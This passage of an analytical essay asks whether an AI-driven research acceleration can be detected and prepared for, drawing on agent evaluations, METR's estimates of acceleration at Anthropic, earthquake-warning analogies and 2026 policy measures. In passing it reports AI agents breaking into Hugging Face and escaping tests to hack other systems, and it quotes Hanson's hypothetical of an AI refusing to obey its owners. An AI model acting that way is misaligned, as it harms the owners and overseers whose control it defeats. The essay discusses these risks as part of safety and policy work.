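A whole research project also requires judgement, and AI has done badly at that. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which agents were given the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, along with six days and $3,000 worth of AI use for each project. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

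The agents completed all the engineering without help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents failed because they gave up on ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

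Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models might do better, though a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model failed in much the same way. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two AI reviewers rated five papers by AI agents high on correctness but low on novelty and clarity, and found none clearly good enough for the main part of a conference.

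Anthropic built a test of judgement alone, called TASTE, in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the answer key an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model Anthropic tested agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. People who expect an explosion soon can cite the figures on agents and code, and sceptics can cite TASTE or the shadow evaluations.

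### Why these figures do not give r

Estimating the returns ratio r requires a record of both research effort and the resulting progress, and each of these indicators covers only a small part of that record.

| Indicator | What it measures | What is missing for r |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | How long agents run | How much useful research they do |
| Anthropic's code | One product of research work | How much the extra code improves AI |
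| TASTE | Agreement with researchers about which proposal is better | How much better choices speed up progress |
| Shadow evaluations | Whether agents can complete a project alone | How much agents speed up projects that people lead |

Even an exact measurement of how much faster AI research has become would not be enough to predict a singularity. Suppose help from AI doubles the speed of research. If r is above 1 once AI does all the research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if r is below 1, diminishing returns gradually use up the gain. Both cases could look the same for the first few months.

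### Anthropic seen from inside

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the closest thing to a direct measurement. It rests partly on an index of many test scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

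Outsiders could not have seen the acceleration clearly. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the leading group determines when an invention arrives, while most people judge from what they can see.

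Even people with access to the evidence disagreed about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended removing key evidence from the public report because it could show competitors how to go faster. This problem will probably grow, since the best evidence of what drives an acceleration is also the most useful to rivals.

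Anthropic tried to define an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research, but people still could not tell whether it had been crossed. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put the factor just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

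Measurement is also getting harder, as METR states in the title of its November report on AI abilities relevant to research. One reason is that AI soon masters each new test. On one test Clark cites, which involves reproducing the results of scientific papers, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, leaving little room to measure further progress.

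Experiments on people have had problems too. In early 2025 METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later experiment, the same developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but both results were also consistent with AI having no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

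Asking people how much AI helps them work is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew from earlier experiments how badly people judge this. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was little evidence of the overall risk.

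### How soon an ideal observer could tell

A total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

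*The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how long it would take to recognise acceleration under much better conditions. It uses the model in which improvements arrive at random times, and measures time from the point when AI does all AI research. An ideal observer sees every improvement, knows how fast improvements came at the start, and knows how much each one would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide whether the rate is steady or increasing, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

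For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = e · ln(1 + h)

Here h is the size of each improvement, and e is the exponent from the feedback equation, 0.39. If improvements are 1 percent each, ℓ is 0.0039 and n is about 130. Each improvement then makes the next one arrive only 0.4 percent faster, which nobody could notice from a single wait because the waits vary randomly. But the effect accumulates, and the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, so doubling the number gives about eight times as much evidence.

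| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time until the decision | Speed of progress by then, compared with the start | Average time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 0.3 months |

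The amount of warning therefore depends on how lumpy progress is, the question Hanson raised. If progress consists of many small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with about ten months left. If it consists of doublings, progress is already 11 times as fast when the observer can recognise the acceleration, and there is a 90 percent chance that between 0.85 and 2.8 months remain. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than the average time left if progress comes in doublings.

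Real observers would need longer with the same data. They do not know the starting rate, and Li and colleagues suspect that having to estimate it would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. They also do not know when the acceleration began or how strong it is. If they test again after every improvement, they need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms. They also see papers and new models rather than every improvement.

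However, real observers can use information that the model leaves out, such as how much research AI agents already do on their own. That amount should rise well before AI does all of the research. Indicators of automation are therefore valuable even though none of them measures r. They could show that the conditions for a feedback loop are approaching, while a test for acceleration works only after the loop has started.

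### Warning after the start

Earthquake early warning also works only after the earthquake has begun. Sensors near the start of the rupture detect the first, weaker waves, which travel through rock at about six kilometres per second. Computers then send an alert that overtakes the more damaging waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second. The damaging waves take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away, and detection takes several of those seconds. Places close to the start of the rupture may get no warning. The first readings also do not reliably show how large the earthquake will become.

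Recognising an accelerating feedback loop would be like detecting an earthquake that has already begun. Part of the warning time would be gone, and observers could not tell from the early data how large the event would become. The notice could be months instead of seconds, though, and people could still intervene in the process, which they cannot do with an earthquake. OpenAI, for example, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. However, engineers cannot test a system meant to detect an intelligence explosion against many past cases and count its false alarms, as they can with an earthquake warning system.

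## Whether a response can be planned without a prediction

Premise 3 of the earthquake argument is that a specific response requires knowing the time or the form of the event. Earthquake engineers know the form but not the time, so their work shows how much people can prepare without a date. For people planning for AI, the form is uncertain too.

### Protection that needs no date

The USGS's *2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model* estimates how strongly the ground could shake across the United States at various levels of probability. Engineers often design for the shaking that a site has a 2 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years. The model is time-independent, meaning it assumes the same earthquake probabilities every year. Officials use it for building codes, and insurers use it to set their rates. Japan plans in a similar way for megaquakes in the Nankai Trough, off its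 Pacific coast, where they have struck every 100 to 200 years. The measures in *Japan updates ‘megaquake’ preparedness plan* include embankments, evacuation buildings and more regular drills.

An evacuation does need a date, and a simple calculation shows why. A measure is worth its cost if

cost < p × loss prevented

where p is the chance that the event happens while the measure is in force. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of a destructive earthquake in the next 50 years. A stronger building protects people for all 50 years, so it is worth having if the extra cost is less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. An evacuation protects people for perhaps a day, and the chance of the earthquake on any given day is about 1 in 173,000. Unless somebody can raise that chance enormously by predicting the day, the evacuation costs far too much. Insurance even depends on ignorance, since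 no company would insure a house that everyone knew would collapse on Tuesday.

A defender of Premise 3 could reply that building codes are general caution, which the earthquake argument allows. But a code can specify how much steel goes into a column. If rules that detailed count as general caution, the argument allows most of the planning that people want to do about AI, so its conclusion is no longer a reason for helplessness.

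### Haiti and Chile

Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* gives figures for two earthquakes that struck six weeks apart in 2010. The comparison suggests how much preparation can achieve.

| | Haiti, 12 January | Chile, 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Deaths | 222,570 (an estimate) | 562 |
| People in the affected area | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
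| Depth | 13 km | 35 km |
| Distance from a large city | 25 km (Port-au-Prince) | 105 km (Concepción) |
| Strongest shaking listed (Mercalli scale) | X, extreme | VIII, severe |
| Economic output per person, 2009 | $674 | $10,142 |
| Government effectiveness (world percentile) | 3 | 85 |

The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as the Haitian one, but it killed about one in 24,000 people in the affected area, compared with one in 20 in Haiti. Chile had strict building codes, and builders mostly followed them. Haiti had almost no standards for the concrete and cinder-block buildings in which most people lived and worked.

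Codes explain only part of the difference. Lovett, in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, points out that the Chilean earthquake was deeper and farther from populated areas. Giant earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which are less effective at knocking down walls. They shake a larger area without necessarily shaking any one place harder. Chile was also 15 times as rich per person and had a far more capable government, and a code does little good if nobody pays for inspectors. The two cases therefore show that a country can prepare well for an earthquake without knowing its date, though not how many lives the codes saved.

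Chile did worse with the tsunami that followed. Florida International University reports serious problems with the country's early warning system, even though the earthquake was itself a warning. The buildings had protected people without anyone having to decide anything that night, but the warning system depended on officials acting correctly within minutes.

### When the form is uncertain too

Scientists knew about Haiti's earthquake risk, but officials and the public thought mainly of hurricanes, which threaten the country almost every year. Preparing for storms does little to protect against earthquakes, so people who plan for the wrong kind of disaster may be nearly as exposed as if they had not planned at all.

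People planning for AI could make the same mistake, since an intelligence explosion might come from better software or from more chips and factories, and might happen inside one company or many. How much this matters depends on the kind of response. A robust response does acceptably well in most scenario classes, so people can carry it out without a prediction. A triggered response is prepared in advance but carried out only when a measurement crosses a threshold. A fitted response is designed for one scenario and may be useless in others.

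According to USGS, the American earthquake warning system, ShakeAlert, sends an alert only if an earthquake is large enough to meet a set threshold, and the alert can then slow trains, open firehouse doors before they jam and close valves in water systems. Engineers chose these steps beforehand, so nobody has to debate them in the few seconds available.

Japan's earthquake law of 1978 was designed around the prediction of one particular earthquake, in the Tokai region. It relied on scientists detecting precursors and raising an alarm up to 72 hours ahead. Robert Geller wrote in The Japan Times (2017) that the system was still running after almost 40 years and had never raised the alarm. Destructive earthquakes struck elsewhere during that time, including off the north-east coast in 2011 and in Kumamoto in 2016. A government panel eventually called for a review of measures that relied on prediction,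 and The Japan Times (2017) welcomed the call in another article.

Triggers can also do harm if people react too strongly. In August 2024, after an earthquake off the island of Kyushu, Japan issued its first advisory that a Nankai megaquake had become more likely. The chance of one within a week was about 0.5 percent. That is roughly 25 to 50 times the chance in an average week, if megaquakes come every 100 to 200 years, but about 199 of 200 such advisories would still be followed by a week without a megaquake. The government asked people to carry on as normal, but Jiji Press reported that many cancelled hotel bookings or hoarded supplies, and some railways slowed or cancelled trains. A critic quoted by The Japan Times (2024) warned that regular advisories could make people complacent and said everyone should always be prepared for a major earthquake.

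### The case for waiting

Even if planning is possible now, it may be better to do it later. Robin Hanson argued this in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He agreed that AI will eventually deserve a great deal of effort, but said that people will know more about the problem later, and that the money they save in the meantime will pay for more work. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could not have founded a useful field of research, because they knew nothing about the technologies or institutions involved.

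Hanson (2022) adds in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked. He expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems that improve gradually and do specialised tasks. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army might refuse to obey its owners, but societies already know this problem from human managers and generals who seize control. Where a failure could injure bystanders, the owner could carry liability insurance.

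Hanson's argument about money is even stronger if one counts AI labour. An investment that returns 5 percent a year after inflation grows by 63 percent in a decade. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI test score falls 13-fold in a year. Someone who plans to use AI for safety research might therefore get far more work for the same money by waiting a year. Forethought accepts this reasoning for some projects. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, there is little point in spending much more today on searching by hand.

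However, Hanson said waiting would be wrong if there were a sudden explosion in one place, which he thought unlikely. Nobody would know when it was coming, so people would have to start early. He called this a "perfectly plausible argument given that scenario". In that case, unpredictability is a reason to prepare now, the opposite of the earthquake argument's conclusion.

Hanson's example of the year 1000 also fits the present badly. People then were more than nine centuries away from nuclear weapons, whereas many forecasters now give AI a substantial chance of taking over AI research within a few years. Hanson wanted to wait until problems appeared in a substantial form, and some have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were real systems whose behaviour researchers could study. Waiting still makes sense for problems that nobody can yet describe, such as how to govern technologies that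 only a superintelligence could invent.

### What cannot wait

In 2014, Toby Ord weighed the same considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted, because distant dangers are blurred and people who work on them early may choose the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

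But other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted effort. Early training is useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred hours of their work. Some research also has to be done in stages, as a skyscraper has to be built floor by floor. Ord was least sure about the need for stages, because business examples suggested that a couple of years might be enough.

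Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people and resources, and leaving most specific research until later. At the time, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. That decade ended in 2024, and many estimates have since moved earlier, so even by his original reasoning much of the specific work is now due.

Forethought adds that some problems will come before AI can help solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence might then belong to that group, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Other problems may come later but have to be dealt with early because institutions are slow. Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, but only after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reports. The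 experts have two more years to produce a text, which may not be binding.

Some agreements, like insurance policies, are possible only while nobody can predict the outcome. Suppose two countries are racing towards superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it, because losing everything would be so bad. They could agree in advance to share, but once one country had won, it would have little reason to sign.

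Some slow projects are still worth starting despite the need to act early. Ord, who gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. The risk that it will come too late removes about a fifth of its expected value. A five-year project that would otherwise do twice as much good as the best short one is therefore still the better choice. Forecasts spread over decades justify a mix of quick and slow projects, and planning only for the median date would leave out both.

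### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want policymakers to rely less on forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no comparable past events to calculate them from. They want governments to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks and recover from them, instead of trying to predict which danger will come.

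They propose measures that help against many kinds of harm, whether from a criminal or a malfunctioning AI. These include better defences against hacking, protection for whistleblowers, AI incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies, because society would then depend on those companies never failing. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

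Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the scepticism behind the first two premises but reject the conclusion that planning is hopeless. Relying on resilience is risky because a society needs time to recover from one shock before the next. If an intelligence explosion packed ten years of change into one, a society that normally needed two years to repair its defences would face another 20 years' worth of change while it did so. And no society can recover from a permanent loss of control. Better defences and reporting are useful whether change is fast or slow, but the two sides disagree about whether they are enough.

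### Four measures in three scenarios

The table below applies the same comparison of costs and benefits to AI, using numbers invented for illustration. If an explosion happens, the assumed chances are 40 percent that it runs through one company's software, 40 percent that it runs through several companies' software, and 20 percent that it depends on chips and industry. The scenario columns and the average show the percentage of the total harm that each measure would prevent, and the cost is a percentage of the same harm.

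| Measure | One company | Several companies | Chips and industry | Average | Cost | Chance of an explosion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors in AI companies for two years | 20 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 0.5 | 3 percent in two years |
| Slowdown triggered by faster progress, ready for two years | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 3 | 7.5 percent in two years |
| Limit on new data centres for two years | 0 | 5 | 60 | 14 | 5 | 36 percent in two years |
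| Taking banks and power grids off the internet for one month | 30 | 30 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 8 percent in that month |

The average for auditors, for example, is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 16. Dividing their cost of 0.5 by 16 gives about 3 percent, so the auditors are worth their cost if the chance of an explosion is higher than that.

If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of an explosion within two years, auditors and the triggered slowdown are worth having even if nobody knows the date or which scenario will occur, but the limit on data centres is not. The limit would become worthwhile if the chip and industry scenario were about 40 percent likely instead of 20, with the remaining chance split equally between the other two. Justifying a measure designed for one scenario therefore requires better evidence about which scenario will occur, but not certainty.

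Going offline for a month is most like an evacuation. A 20 percent chance spread evenly over 24 months is about 0.8 percent per month, but the measure needs a chance of 8 percent to be justified. A forecaster would have to identify a month that is ten times as dangerous as average, which nobody can do today. Premise 3 is nearly true for expensive measures that protect people only briefly.

Forecasts still matter for the other measures. On these figures, someone who puts the chance of an explosion within two years at 1 percent should reject all four. Different guesses about costs would also change the results, and the triggered slowdown has the value given in the table only if somebody detects the acceleration in time and companies obey the agreement.

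### How early a response has to start

A trigger has to leave enough time to carry out the response. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how much is needed in its model of random improvements, assuming that each improvement doubles software quality. Let d be the average time the next doubling takes at the current pace. There is a 95 percent chance that at least 2.148 × d remains before the blow-up. To be 95 percent sure of finishing a response in time, one therefore has to start while

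d ≥ length of the response / 2.148

A response that takes twelve months has to start while software's doubling time, d, is still at least 5.6 months. A one-month response can start as late as when software doubles every two weeks, but a two-year response has to start while a doubling still takes more than 11 months.

In the model, d is 4.5 months when AI takes over all AI research. A twelve-month response that began that day would have a 14 percent chance of coming too late. A response could take no more than 9.7 months if it were to have a 95 percent chance of finishing in time. Anything slower, such as negotiating a treaty, would have to begin earlier, while people were still doing some of the research and the model did not yet apply.

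Waiting until the acceleration is statistically clear leaves much less time. With doublings, even the ideal observer described earlier could be 95 percent sure of finishing a response only if it took less than 26 days. Stopping a training run in that time might be possible if the company, its auditors and the government had already agreed on how to do it, but would hardly be possible if the government first had to pass a law.

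The limit depends on the size of each improvement. By the same method, a twelve-month response could wait until the doubling time had fallen to 3.5 months if progress came in steps of 1 percent, but would have to start at 7.8 months if it came in tenfold jumps. These figures also assume that people know how strong the feedback is, which they do not. To be safe, a planner should therefore start earlier than the calculated limit or speed up the response.

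### People can change the outcome

Companies could slow AI progress by giving their AI researchers other work, whereas nobody can slow an earthquake. In the same model, permanently moving half of these researchers from capability work to safety work would multiply the time to blow-up by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The average time would rise from 19 months to 50, and the longest response that is 95 percent sure to finish in time would rise from 9.7 months to about 25. A response that had been too slow could then succeed without any better prediction of the date.

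Diverting a fixed share of AI research effort only delays the explosion in this model, but diverting a growing share can prevent it. If companies diverted 47 percent of the effort by the time software was ten times as good as it was at the start, and 85 percent by the time it was a thousand times as good, growth would be exponential and never reach infinity. That would not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues construct an example in which nearly all the effort eventually goes into overseeing AI, but oversight keeps falling further behind because progress in oversight gets harder more quickly than progress in AI. Competition is another obstacle, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

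People's reactions to a warning can make it wrong, but a forecaster who knows how they will react can allow for this. Suppose the chance of an explosion by some date would be 60 percent without a warning, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast make companies careful enough to reduce the chance by four points. Publishing 60 percent would lower the chance to 36 percent, but publishing 43 percent would lower it to about 43, so that forecast would be right. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon proved that an election forecast of this kind always exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the number published.

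Forecasters do not know how people will react, so it is more useful to tell decision-makers how likely an intelligence explosion is if companies continue at full speed and how likely it is if they slow down. Doctors do this when they explain a patient's chances with and without an operation, though weather forecasters need not do it for storms. If a government slowed AI down and no explosion followed, it could not be certain that the slowdown was the reason, just as a patient who recovers after an operation might have recovered anyway.

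### What governments did in 2026

Governments have already started to act without agreeing on when a singularity would happen or what form it would take. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

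Auditing could be a fairly robust measure because auditors could examine AI systems that a company has not released, and they would not need to know whether better algorithms or more chips are driving progress. But the accord is based on the assumption that the danger will come from companies that have signed it. It would do little about an explosion in a Chinese laboratory, or one that began after someone stole a model. The auditors' usefulness will also depend on how much companies let them see.

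The European Union has stronger legal powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can cover many kinds of harm, but they work best against companies that sell their models in Europe. If an intelligence explosion occurred in systems that a company used only for its own research, the Commission might learn of it late or lack the authority to act. The article also reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption already covers the tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems.

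One part of the EU's AI Act relies more directly on AI progress taking a particular form. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so must meet stricter rules, if developers used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Forethought estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that just reaches the threshold today with one twenty-seventh of the computation in three years. In a software explosion, the computation needed would fall even faster. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to know how capable they were. Tests of ability would therefore be a more robust trigger than computation alone.

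### The cost of preparing for the wrong thing

A badly chosen response can be worse than none. Export controls on advanced chips might help the United States keep its lead if an intelligence explosion comes within a few years, but Ord warns that over a decade they could give China a reason and enough time to build a stronger chip industry. A government that took control of the leading AI company to make it safer would also concentrate power, which Forethought considers one of the main dangers of such an explosion. Forethought would rather have many parties keep access to the best AI, and data centres spread across democratic countries.

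Delay can also do harm. At the tenfold pace that Forethought expects, delaying safe progress by a year would postpone about ten years' worth of new medicines and other inventions, and some people would die whom those advances could have saved. If the progress would have been unsafe, the delay might prevent a disaster. Planners have to weigh these possibilities without knowing whether the progress would be safe.

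When two measures offer similar protection, the one that is easier to undo is the better choice, unless it is so easy to undo that companies abandon it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A government can dismiss an auditor or let a temporary limit expire, and a company can restart a training run that it stopped because of a false alarm. It is harder to correct a treaty that fixes the wrong rules for decades or a state agency with sole control of the most powerful AI.
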